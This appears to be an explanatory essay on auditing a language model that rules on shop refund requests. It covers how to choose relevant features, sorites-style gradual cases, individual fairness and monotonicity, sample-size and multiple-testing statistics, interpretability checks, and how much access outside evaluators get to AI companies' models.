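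Greenawalt's example doesn't refute step 3, since we still need a standard to tell us that the twins are alike. Burton objected that rules can't supply this standard as easily as Westen supposed. He imagines that one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy and another makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but nobody can deduce from those words that it protects the first kind of hanging and not the second. We see the difference by comparing hanging an effigy with making a speech against the governor, and hanging the governor with killing one's spouse. Burton argued that if equality is empty because it needs outside values, then so are rules. He took this to show that Westen's method proves too much, and he kept both rules and equality.

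Burton counts "reasonableness" and "good faith" among the legal terms that don't refer to anything observable. An auditor therefore can't derive a complete list of relevant features from the words "reasonable excuse" before comparing letters. People work out what the words cover partly by asking whether a week of flu is more like a hospital stay or more like forgetting.

In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a later article about precedent, Schauer accepts that the maxim is nearly useless without a criterion of likeness, and adds that people ascribe likeness to cases rather than discover it. A pass/fail course gives excellent and barely adequate work the same grade, although everyone knows they differ. Courts that follow precedent likewise ignore some differences, even relevant ones, for the sake of stability and predictability. On this account, a shop that wants customers to be able to predict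 its rulings could decide that apologies don't count, even if an apology is weak evidence of good faith. Its list of relevant features would then be partly a policy choice, and customers could reasonably ask to see the list.

### Forty flips and an apology

Suppose an auditor prepares 200 pairs of letters that are identical except that one letter in each pair includes the sentence "I am sorry for writing so late." The model always gives the same ruling for the same letter, so the noise floor is zero. Its rulings differ on 40 pairs: the apology turns a refusal into a grant in 36 and a grant into a refusal in 4. The table shows how many of these hypothetical flips are faults under three lists of relevant features.

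| Status of an apology on the list | Flips that are faults | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 40 | 20% |
| Counts for a refund, as a sign of good faith | 4 | 2% |
| Counts against a refund, as an admission of blame | 36 | 18% |

If the shop tolerates faults in up to 5% of pairs, the model fails under two of the lists and passes under the other. Testing more letters would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't help the auditor decide which row to use.

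Even if apologies are relevant, they don't justify every flip in the expected direction. Suppose 10 of the 36 customers whose refusals became grants had given no excuse. Good faith may strengthen a doubtful excuse, but the rule still requires one. These 10 flips are therefore also faults, which brings the total to 14, or 7%, and the model now fails under all three lists. An auditor who classes a property as relevant should also state in advance which rulings that property may change.

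The flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva produced by changing the narrator's point of view raise the same problem. They are faults only if a first-person account deserves no more weight than a second-hand one.

### Where a list can come from

An auditor would naturally start with the rule's text and purpose. The words "reasonable excuse" make the obstacle and the length of the delay relevant, but not a surname. The purpose can add considerations missing from the text. If the shop set its deadline so it could resell returned coats before spring, a delay in March may matter more than the same delay in November. But a purpose can be as hard to interpret as a rule. Burton points out that a purpose stated in general terms itself needs interpreting, while a purpose tied to one historical case leaves open how far to generalise from it.

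Anti-discrimination law can make a property irrelevant whatever the rule's author intended. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) quotes a provision of Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination. The provision makes an employment practice unlawful if race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the practice. Someone who audits a hiring model in the United States can therefore list these properties as irrelevant without asking the employer. The provision covers only employment, so it doesn't help with cases about refunds, apologies or spelling.

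Experts sometimes provide a catalogue, such as the 26 trade-secret factors in CATO. Each factor favours a particular side, so the auditor can predict which way a ruling should move when a fact changes. A catalogue of typical considerations is weaker evidence about what is irrelevant, because an unusual fact may matter even if it isn't listed. The shop has no such catalogue. The nearest equivalent is HMRC's guidance on tax excuses, in which HMRC warns officers against relying on categories alone.

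A public survey could show which properties people dispute. If 98% of customers said surnames should not count, but customers split 55–45 over apologies (invented figures), the auditor would have good reason to treat surnames as irrelevant and apologies as contested. The survey should cover what people think ought to count, not just how they would rule, because a name might influence their rulings too. The 55% majority would not settle what the shop's rule means, but the shop might want to know about it.

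The auditor can also stipulate a list of relevant features. The findings are then conditional, such as "if apologies are irrelevant, the model fails on 20% of pairs". The list is most useful if the auditor writes it down before seeing any rulings. A list stipulated by the shop has more authority, because the shop wrote the rule and can amend it.

The last possible source is the model itself. An auditor can ask it which features are relevant, but its answer is poor evidence of what the rule requires and, as the résumé study by Karvonen and Marks showed, of what the model uses. The auditor can still test whether the model's rulings are consistent with its answer.

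### Trimming features by hand

A list made in advance can include only properties that somebody has thought of. SHIFT, a method introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), instead starts by finding the features that a classifier uses. A person then judges which of them are relevant to the classifier's task.

They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, with activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the data gave no indication of whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The researchers then applied SHIFT:

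1. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the classifier's accuracy, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. For each of these, they read the texts on which it was most active and looked at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it.
3. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women.
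4. They set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
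|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After trimming | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After trimming and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Trimming removed most of this dependence, and retraining on the same one-sided data brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The researchers also used balanced data, which an auditor often wouldn't have, to find and remove the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%, so human judgement did at least as well as using the balanced data. They could not repeat the trimming with individual neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

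These results are strong, but nobody disputes that gender is irrelevant to whether somebody is a nurse. An auditor removing features from a refund model would find some that are equally easy to judge, such as one for surnames. But one person might remove a feature that responded to apologies while another kept it, and the two edited models would give different rulings. SHIFT identifies the features to consider, but the person applying it still has to decide which are relevant. The auditor could ask several people to judge each feature separately, without telling them which rulings it affects, and class it as contested if they disagree.

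### Can a test change only a customer's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can vary sex or race in isolation, even if everybody agrees that they are irrelevant. They criticise causal diagrams such as the one for admissions at Berkeley, in which one arrow runs from sex to the choice of department and another from sex to the decision. These diagrams assume *modularity*, which means that one can alter one arrow without changing anything else. For sex, this would mean that the category stays the same however much we change its supposed effects.

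Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. A causal diagram might show Catholicism causing people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe that the Pope is infallible. An individual Catholic can skip Mass or disagree with the Pope. But if all Catholics worshipped at a temple on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would no longer be the religion we know, because such practices are part of what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category likewise consists partly in facts that the diagrams show as its effects, such as more men than women applying to study mathematics.

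They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is being irrational and may be acting wrongly, but attached earlobes have no social significance, so the wrong is different from the one that worries us in sex discrimination. Treating sex as a bodily trait like earlobes, separate from its social meaning, leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctive. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a similar problem for race, arguing that counterfactual tests of fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

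An auditor can still change "David" to "Sarah" in a refund letter and compare the rulings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision. When they mention audit studies, they object to how most people interpret them. If changing the name changes the ruling, the model has used something the rule gives no weight to, and the auditor can report this as a fault without any theory of sex. The auditor should not claim to have isolated the effect of sex from everything associated with it.

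Their objection casts more doubt on a passing result than on a failing one. A model might treat David and Sarah identically but give less weight to "I was caring for a sick relative" than to "I was travelling for work". If most of the shop's customers who care for relatives are women, the model will refuse more women, partly because of a role that is part of the social meaning of being a woman. Swapping names can't reveal this, because both letters contain the same excuse. The auditor could compare the two excuses directly, but would then have to decide how much weight caring deserves. Erasing gender inside the model doesn't avoid this difficulty either, since the edit might also remove information about caring.

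### Auditing without an agreed list

One response to these disputes is to test only properties that are irrelevant on every serious reading of the rule. Surnames and typefaces qualify in the refund case, as does spelling in letters about illness. If changing one of these properties flips decisions more often than the noise floor, the inconsistency is hard to excuse. But the test covers very little, since a model could pass it and still decide most borderline cases on the customer's tone or the presence of an apology. The auditor also still has to decide which readings are serious, though it is easier to agree that a customer's name is irrelevant than to agree on the best reading.

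The auditor can include contested properties by reporting a separate result for each list, as in the table of apologies. Five contested properties, each of which might count for a refund, against it or not at all, give 3⁵ = 243 possible lists, but the auditor needs to report only 5 × 3 = 15 fault rates if each pair of letters varies only one property. Readers can then apply whichever list they accept. The auditor should publish the lists before testing, because a shop that chose among all 243 afterwards could probably find one that its model passed.

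Some conclusions hold whichever list is used. In the original count of 40 flips, at least 4 were faults under each of the three lists, because every list counts flips in at least one direction as faults. If the flips had been divided 20–20, at least 20 of the 200 pairs, or 10%, would have contained a fault under any of the lists. In general, if a flips go one way and b go the other, the minimum number of faults is the smaller of a and b. This holds only if an apology has the same status in every letter and the flips aren't noise, which would also tend to go both ways.

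A third approach compares the model's rulings with its own list of relevant facts. The auditor asks the model, in a separate conversation, which facts count for or against a refund. If it answers that apologies have no bearing, the 40 flips contradict that answer, and nobody has to decide what an apology means. The auditor should ask several times and in several wordings, since a list that changes between conversations is not a stable standard. A model can also pass this test with a bad list. If the list includes being a long-standing customer, the model passes as long as it favours such customers consistently, and if the list includes every detail that might matter, the model can hardly fail. The shop should therefore review the list before relying on the result.

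How much agreement an audit needs about which features are relevant depends on the finding. Giving the model the same letter twice requires no list of relevant features, because the two inputs are identical. Testing the effect of surnames requires agreement only on whether surnames are relevant. Only the broad claim that a model treats all like letters alike requires a complete list.

People can agree on even a complete list of relevant features without agreeing on the rulings. The two judges who reached opposite rulings on the customer with flu could both accept that the timing of an illness is relevant and that a surname isn't. They disagreed only about how much weight to give the timing, which the list doesn't have to specify. For some rules, people may not agree even on the list. Judges applying the rule about clearly recognising a right to equality, for example, may not know which facts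 about a reply are relevant. An auditor of that rule can still test for contradictions and for the influence of names, but could say little about whether the model responds to the right considerations.

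## Can a gradual series of cases be ruled on without arbitrariness?

People can agree that a longer delay counts against a refund without knowing how long is too long. Suppose 30 customers had the same flu in the week before the deadline and sent letters that were identical except that the first was one day late, the second two days late, and so on up to 30 days. The shop should clearly grant the refund after one day and clearly refuse it after 30. A single extra day hardly seems enough to make a reasonable excuse unreasonable, but a model that decides the first and last cases correctly must at some point grant one customer a refund and refuse the customer who wrote a day later.

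This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves no sand. The refund version assumes that a one-day delay is excusable, and that if a delay of any given length is excusable, so is a delay one day longer. It follows that a 30-day delay is excusable. The same reasoning in reverse, from the refusal at 30 days, implies that even a one-day delay is inexcusable.

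An auditor who treated neighbouring letters as like cases would therefore find at least one fault in every model that handles the clear cases correctly.

### A million concerts

Courts have the same problem. Endicott (1997) illustrates it in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* with a British law against raves. Whether a concert counts as a rave depends partly on whether the music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people nearby. Endicott imagines a million organisers in court at once, each with a concert imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The loudest tormented a whole county, and the quietest was one person playing "Greensleeves" on a Walkman. The judge has to convict or acquit each organiser, so two people whose concerts sounded the same will get opposite verdicts. Endicott argues that the judge has no better way to choose the last guilty organiser than flipping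 a coin, and concludes that courts cannot always treat like cases alike.

Dworkin would have the judge look beyond the word "distress" to the principles behind the law. Endicott replies that principles such as protecting liberty are vague too. A precise cutoff, such as the last concert to distress some exact share of residents, would not help, because a difference so small and accidental could not justify convicting one organiser and acquitting the next. Dworkin also thought that a court's need to reach a decision counts against the view that the law is indeterminate. Endicott answers that either verdict would meet that need, so the need gives no reason to prefer one.

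Endicott includes "reasonable" among the words that produce such series, but *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* argues that value words like "reasonable" are not truly vague in the philosophical sense. In the refund series, however, only the delay varies, and the model has to change its answer somewhere in the series, whatever we call the uncertainty.

### How far can the chance fall?

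The auditor might allow a gradual switch by looking at the model's chance of granting each letter, which repeated sampling can estimate. Suppose the auditor requires this chance to change by at most 0.03 between neighbouring letters. Let p₁ be the chance for the letter that is one day late and p₃₀ the chance for the letter that is 30 days late. There are 29 steps between them, so

p₁ − p₃₀ = (p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p₂₉ − p₃₀) ≤ 29 × 0.03 = 0.87

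A model that always grants the refund after one day must therefore also grant it at least 13% of the time after 30 days. It could split the errors between the two ends, granting 93.5% of the time after one day and 6.5% after 30, but it can't always be right about both. To always be right about both, its grant rate would have to fall by at least 1/29, or about 3.4 percentage points, between some pair of consecutive days.

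The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the series. If the letters were an hour apart, there would be 696 steps, and a model could go from always granting to always refusing in steps of about 0.14 percentage points. A model whose chance of granting falls steadily would fail the daily test and pass the hourly one, although its behaviour is the same in both. The auditor should therefore set the tolerance per day of delay instead of per pair of letters.

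### Similar chances for similar customers

Individual fairness, a standard from computer science, links the permitted difference in treatment to the difference between the cases. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider classifiers that give each person a probability of each outcome. For every two people x and y, they require

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people for the task, Mx and My are the outcome probabilities the classifier gives them, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. When the only outcomes are grant and refuse, this is the difference in the chance of a refund. *FairExpand* (2025) gives a version that multiplies the distance by a constant, so an auditor can loosen or tighten the standard without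 remeasuring every distance.

With a tolerance of 0.03 a day, the two ends of the refund series are 0.87 apart, so the model cannot treat them in completely opposite ways. A distance of 1/29 per day would let the chance of a refund fall steadily from 1 to 0. A model can therefore satisfy individual fairness and still get the clear cases right, as long as whoever sets the distances (perhaps a regulator) puts those cases far enough apart. Individual fairness is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everyone also satisfies it, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

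They also consider limiting the ratio between two people's probabilities instead of the difference. A model that is certain about one letter must then be certain about all of them. If the chance of refusal after one day is zero, the chance after two days must also be zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The same applies to each later day, so everyone gets a refund. The model can still be nearly certain, because if each probability may change by a factor of up to 1.35 per day, the chance of refusal can rise from 0.6% to 99.4% over the 30 letters.

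*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) objects that checking one input may require comparing it with every other possible input. The refund series avoids this because the distances between its letters add up, so if all 29 neighbouring pairs meet the difference version of the standard, all 435 possible pairs do too. Real letters also differ in the illness, the evidence and the notice the customer gave, so they don't form a single line. The paper adds that an input only represents a person, and may do so badly. Two customers with the same flu can describe it very differently, so comparing letters may miss unfairness between customers.

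### The cost of ruling by lot

If the chance of a refund falls by 1/29 each day, a customer who writes 15 days late has a 52% chance. Two customers with identical letters would get different rulings half the time. Averaged over all 30 delays, the figure is 32%. Customers one day apart have almost equal chances, but about ten of the 29 such pairs would still get different rulings, compared with one pair under a fixed cut-off.

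The shop could instead make a single draw, picking the last day for refunds at random from 1 to 29 and applying it to every letter. Before the draw, each customer would have the same chance of a refund as in the separate lotteries. Dwork and colleagues' condition concerns each person's chances separately, so the single draw meets it too.

| Method | Largest fall in chance per day | Neighbouring pairs with different rulings | Identical letters with different rulings |
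|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 100 points | 1 of 29 | 0% |
| Separate draw for each letter | 3.4 points | 9.7 of 29 on average | 32% on average |
| One draw for all letters | 3.4 points before the draw | 1 of 29 | 0% |

A language model that chooses its words partly at random makes a separate draw for each letter, so it has the disadvantages in the middle row. After a single draw, the shop has an ordinary cut-off, and customers on either side of it get opposite rulings, even though their chances were closer together before the draw.

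Partial refunds would avoid both the lottery and the sudden switch. The shop could pay 52% of the price to a customer who wrote 15 days late, though it would have to amend its rule, which doesn't provide for partial refunds. Endicott doubts that graded outcomes remove the underlying problem. Nothing in "reasonable excuse" makes 52% more correct than 50%, just as no exact sum is the correct compensation for chronic backache.

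### How much does the maxim decide?

Westen and his critics debated whether "treat like cases alike" requires anything at all. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) define the maxim formally and conclude that it requires too much. They derive two well-known principles from it, Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Dworkin's principle of integrity, so it can't be empty. But it also decides far more cases than we would want, and in ways that they expect most philosophers and legal theorists to reject. In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2018) made a different criticism, that the maxim gives no moral reason for any particular decision.

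The refund series shows how a strict maxim can decide too much. Suppose two letters count as alike if their lateness differs by at most one day, and like letters must get the same ruling. Once the shop grants a refund for the letter that is one day late, it must also grant one at two days, then three, and eventually 30. If it had started by refusing the letter that was 30 days late, it would have had to refuse all the others.

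Treating like cases alike does not require one ruling for the whole series if "alike" means equal in every relevant respect, because a delay of 12 days is not equal to one of 13. Minimal pairs that differ only in a surface cue are still alike under this stricter definition. The auditor can therefore demand identical treatment for two versions of a letter that differ only in spelling, without demanding it for neighbouring letters in the series.

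### What an auditor can demand instead

Even if nobody knows where the cut-off should be, or there is no correct one, a longer delay shouldn't make a refund more likely. It is therefore a fault if the model refuses a refund after 12 days and grants it after 13, with everything else equal. Rulings are called monotone if they only ever move in one direction as a relevant consideration grows. When the model's rulings vary between runs, the auditor can compare grant rates instead, and should sample any apparent reversal again, since 29 comparisons will produce some by chance.

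When several considerations vary, this test applies only to some pairs. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) includes a formal rule under which a past case bears on a new one only if the new case has at least the same factors in favour of the side that won, and no additional factors against that side. In the refund example, suppose the model refunded someone who had a week of flu and wrote nine days late. It should then also refund someone who had two weeks of equally bad flu and wrote equally late. If the second customer wrote 12 days late, the test doesn't apply, because the excuse is better but the delay is worse. Endicott's concerts raise the same difficulty, since a louder concert may also be shorter.

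A model that refuses everybody is monotone, so the auditor must also check the clear cases at both ends. Between them, the cut-off should not move when only surface cues change. The auditor can test this by writing all 30 letters twice, once with clean spelling and once with mistakes. Suppose the model grants refunds up to day 12 for the clean letters but only up to day 8 for the misspelled ones (invented figures). The spelling mistakes then give a customer four fewer days to claim a refund. This shift in the cut-off is more informative than a flip rate, which depends on the letters in the test. Four of these 30 pairs flip, but none would have flipped if the auditor had used only letters up to a week late. The auditor should present each letter in a separate conversation, because earlier rulings could influence later ones.

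Relevant considerations should be able to move the cut-off. A customer with a broken hip might reasonably get more time than one with flu, and a model that applies the same cut-off to both may be ignoring severity.

Near the cut-off, the model should also flag the case as close. If it labels a delay of 12 days plainly reasonable and one of 13 days plainly unreasonable, it misdescribes both. A figure such as "60% sure" may not mean much if there is no correct ruling. The model could instead estimate how many competent readers would grant the refund, and the auditor could compare that estimate with real people's answers. The shop could then send the close cases to staff. Endicott's point that "clear case" is itself a vague term applies here too, because there will be a last letter that the model grants without flagging it as close. But that line matters less, since the next customer gets a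 review instead of a refusal.

### Arbitrary in place or in application

A cut-off at day 12 is arbitrary in place if nothing in the rule favours it over day 11 or day 13. It is arbitrary in application if something irrelevant, such as spelling or a random draw, decides which side of it a customer falls on. A customer who writes 13 days late and misses a refund can complain about the place, but moving the cut-off would only give someone else the same complaint. A customer who writes nine days late and loses a refund because of spelling mistakes has a better complaint, because the shop could have avoided this without refusing anyone else.

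Endicott's account of arbitrary government supports this distinction. He argues that when the law is vague, judges sometimes have to make choices it doesn't determine, because they still have a duty to resolve the dispute. In his view, such a choice is objectionable only if it departs from the reasons behind the law. Penalising misspellings departs from those reasons, but choosing day 12 need not.

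A related rule can sometimes also make the choice of cutoff less arbitrary. Endicott suggests that if a by-law requires cyclists to use lights "after dark", a magistrate might reasonably adopt the precise times at which other laws require cars to use theirs. If the shop already gives customers 14 days to report a damaged parcel, it would have some reason to use 14 days here too.

The shop could go further and replace "reasonable excuse" with a fixed limit for everyone. Endicott warns that greater precision can make a rule more arbitrary. A decibel limit would cover some harmless concerts and miss some distressing ones. Under a 12-day limit, the shop would refuse a customer who had spent 13 days in intensive care. The shop would also still have to interpret the limit, just as courts must interpret tighter definitions of "vehicle". For example, it would have to decide whether a letter posted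 on day 12 and delivered on day 14 was in time.

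## How would the tests be combined into an audit of one rule?

Suppose the shop keeps the words "reasonable excuse" and hires an auditor to find out whether irrelevant details affect its model's rulings. The audit's results are invented, but the statistical methods are standard.

### Before the first ruling

The auditor writes and dates the relevance list. The relevant considerations are how severe the obstacle was, when in the refund period it occurred, how long the customer waited afterwards, and whether the customer gave notice. The surname, spelling, layout, greeting and any remark about the weather are irrelevant. People disagree about whether an apology is relevant, so the auditor will report the results separately under each view.

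The shop then signs the list, which commits it to claims that the auditor can try to refute, such as "spelling does not affect refunds". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar design for safety assessments, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. The shop also agrees in advance to tolerate a flip rate up to 3 percentage points above the noise floor.

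Next, the auditor collects 1,400 borderline letters, each about a different customer. A letter counts as borderline if three people read it and disagree about the refund. Another 200 letters serve as controls, half with plainly good excuses and half with plainly bad ones. The auditor makes five edited copies of each borderline letter, one for each irrelevant property, and checks that the edits haven't changed any dates or facts.

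The auditor gives the model every letter with the shop's full prompt, because simple prompts can hide bias, as Karvonen and Marks found with résumés. In their tests, different combinations of realistic details changed the bias unpredictably, so the auditor should test each version of the prompt that the shop uses. In this audit, a one-line prompt gives a flip rate of 8.3% for spelling, barely above the 8% noise floor. The shop's real prompt, which includes an instruction to approve only the strongest claims, gives 12%. Testing more letters with the one-line prompt would only make the estimate more precise for a prompt that the shop doesn't use with customers.

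### How many letters?

The significance level of a test is the chance of a false alarm when the cue has no effect. Its power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing a flip rate p₁ from a noise floor p₂ requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A trial in one condition compares a letter with its edited copy, and a trial in the other compares two readings of the same letter. For 12% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1792 / 0.0016, or about 880. If spelling raised the flip rate only to 10%, the auditor would need about 3,200.

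These trials must be independent. An auditor who wrote 88 stories and paraphrased each one ten times would have 880 letters, but if a model's answers vary for one version of a story, they will probably vary for the others. If the results for paraphrases of the same story have a correlation of 0.2, the 880 letters provide only as much information as 880 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 314, independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) when test questions come in related groups.

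*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the problem by resampling. In the refund case, the auditor would repeatedly draw stories at random, each with all its paraphrases, and measure how much the flip rate varied between draws. The paper also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error were half its correct size, an effect that appeared to be 3.5 standard errors from zero would be only 1.75 away and no longer significant at the 5% level.

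### Five cues and one fault

Testing five cues at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the cues has an effect (1 − 0.95⁵, treating the tests as independent). Holm's method reduces this chance to at most 5%. The auditor ranks the cues by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cue had no effect. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on, and the auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Detecting a rise from 8% to 12% at the 1% level takes about 1,300 trials per condition, so this audit uses 1,400 letters.

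The correction works only if it covers every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies it to all the comparisons, not just the ones a user might want to report. The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. That method would suit an auditor searching hundreds of cues for a few to investigate further.

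The table gives the results, with a noise floor of 8% for every cue to keep it simple.

| Cue | Flip rate | Excess (95% interval), in points | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 12.0% | 4.0 (1.8 to 6.2) | 0.0004 | Fault |
| Weather | 10.2% | 2.2 (0.1 to 4.3) | 0.04 | Inconclusive |
| Layout | 8.6% | 0.6 (−1.4 to 2.6) | 0.6 | Within tolerance |
| Surname | 8.4% | 0.4 (−1.6 to 2.4) | 0.7 | Within tolerance |
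| Greeting | 8.2% | 0.2 (−1.8 to 2.2) | 0.8 | Within tolerance |

The remark about the weather would have counted as a fault if it had been the only cue tested. After the correction, the audit hasn't shown that the remark matters, but it hasn't shown that the remark is harmless either, because the true excess could be as high as 4.3 points. The auditor can call the surname's effect tolerable only because the whole interval lies below the 3-point limit. A large p-value would not have been enough, since a very small audit would give large p-values for almost any cue.

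Misspelling the letter changed the decision in 168 of the 1,400 pairs. In 128 of them only the correctly spelled letter led to a refund, and in 40 only the misspelled one did, so the mistakes lowered the grant rate by 6.3 points. If the mistakes were as likely to help a customer as to hurt one, a split this uneven would almost never occur. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence here than their number, and an auditor with fewer letters could rely on it. But checking only the direction would miss a cue that helped some customers as often as it hurt others.

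The auditor also has to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, which contain a known effect that the test should find. In this audit, the null test compares two batches of readings of the same letters. The positive controls are 200 pairs in which a relevant fact changes, such as a hospital stay shortened from three weeks to one day. The ruling changes in 71% of these pairs. The model also rules correctly on all 200 clear letters. Its true error rate on such letters could still be as high as 1.5%, because a model with that rate would get all 200 right about 5% of the time.

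### Looking inside the refund model

To explain this one fault, the auditor trains probes for severity and spelling on a separate set of letters. Both probes work almost perfectly, so the model represents both properties.

The auditor then erases the spelling direction and repeats the test. The flip rate falls from 12% to 8.5%, while edits of the same size in random directions leave it at 11.9%. Erasing the severity direction changes 45% of the rulings, so edits at these layers can affect the decision. The model still rules correctly on 199 of the 200 clear letters after the spelling edit, so the edit doesn't seem to have broken it. The penalty therefore seems to depend on the spelling direction.

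To find out how much of the misspelling penalty passes through credibility, the auditor copies the model's credibility value from its run on each misspelled letter into its run on the clean version. This lowers the average chance of a refund by 4.5 percentage points, so about 70% of the 6.3-point penalty passes through credibility. Copying the value from other well-spelled letters with equally good excuses changes the chance by only 0.2 points. When the model reads the misspelled letter with credibility held at its clean value, the chance still drops by 1.5 points. The remaining 0.3 points come from the interaction between the two effects.

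Finally, the auditor traces some individual rulings. Noise alone would have produced about 112 flips, so to avoid wasting work on those, the auditor first sends both versions of each flipped pair to the model another 20 times and finds 95 pairs in which the grant rates differ by at least 40 percentage points. The auditor then traces 20 of these pairs, drawn at random, and finds a strong path from spelling through credibility to the refusal in 14 of them. With only 20 graphs, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

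The auditor can report that, with the shop's current prompt, spelling mistakes lower borderline customers' chance of a refund by about 6 percentage points, mostly by making the model treat their letters as less credible. The report should include the relevance list, all five cues, the prompts and the separate results for apologies. The auditor should also explain how the 20 pairs to trace were chosen, because they don't represent all of the shop's letters.

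### When the results disagree

Many audits would not turn out so neatly. The table shows how an auditor could read four combinations of results.

| Result | What the auditor can conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings stable, erasure has no effect | There is no sign that the cue matters for these letters and this prompt | Whether erasing severity changes rulings, then new letters and other prompts |
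| Rulings stable, but the cue has an effect inside the model | The model uses the cue, but too weakly to change these rulings, or something else cancels its effect | Letters closer to the cut-off, and letters without the cancelling influence |
| Rulings flip, no mediator found | The cue changes rulings by an unknown route | Other layers, groups of components, and accidental changes in the edited letters |
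| Rulings flip, route found | The cue changes rulings, and the auditor has a probable explanation | Switching off the route in new letters, and the whole audit again after any repair |

An internal effect without flips is the easiest result to misread, because it could be either a small penalty for bad spelling or a correction for it. If the auditor reported every internal effect as a fault, the shop might remove a correction, leaving customers who spell badly worse off. The auditor should therefore use mediation analysis to tell the two apart before reporting a fault.

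If changing the spelling flips the rulings, the audit has found a fault even if the auditor finds no mediator, because customers are still losing refunds over their spelling. The missing mediator matters mainly for the repair, since without it the shop doesn't know which part of the model to change.

### Who could run the audit?

Anyone who can send letters to the model can count flips. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. The results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and testing this way avoids some of the risks of deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this. For the refund rule,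 black-box access is enough to establish the spelling penalty. Probes require access to the model's activations, while erasure, patching and tracing also require permission to change them.

If the shop runs an open model on its own computers, it can give the auditor all of this. If it rents a commercial model over the internet, it usually can't, because the developer keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training). Most published internal tests therefore use open models, though Anthropic's researchers traced the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest model that Karvonen and Marks edited had 27 billion parameters, and most of the other internal experiments discussed here used models with 8 billion or fewer. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, although their developers rarely publish their sizes.

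AI companies have recently promised outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Later that month, OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training but named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

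In October, Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact certain details of a model's architecture, which might include a finding about which layer carries a spelling penalty.

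In its first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. A refund audit redacted the same way might report that spelling affects rulings without giving the flip rates or the paths, so nobody else could check it.

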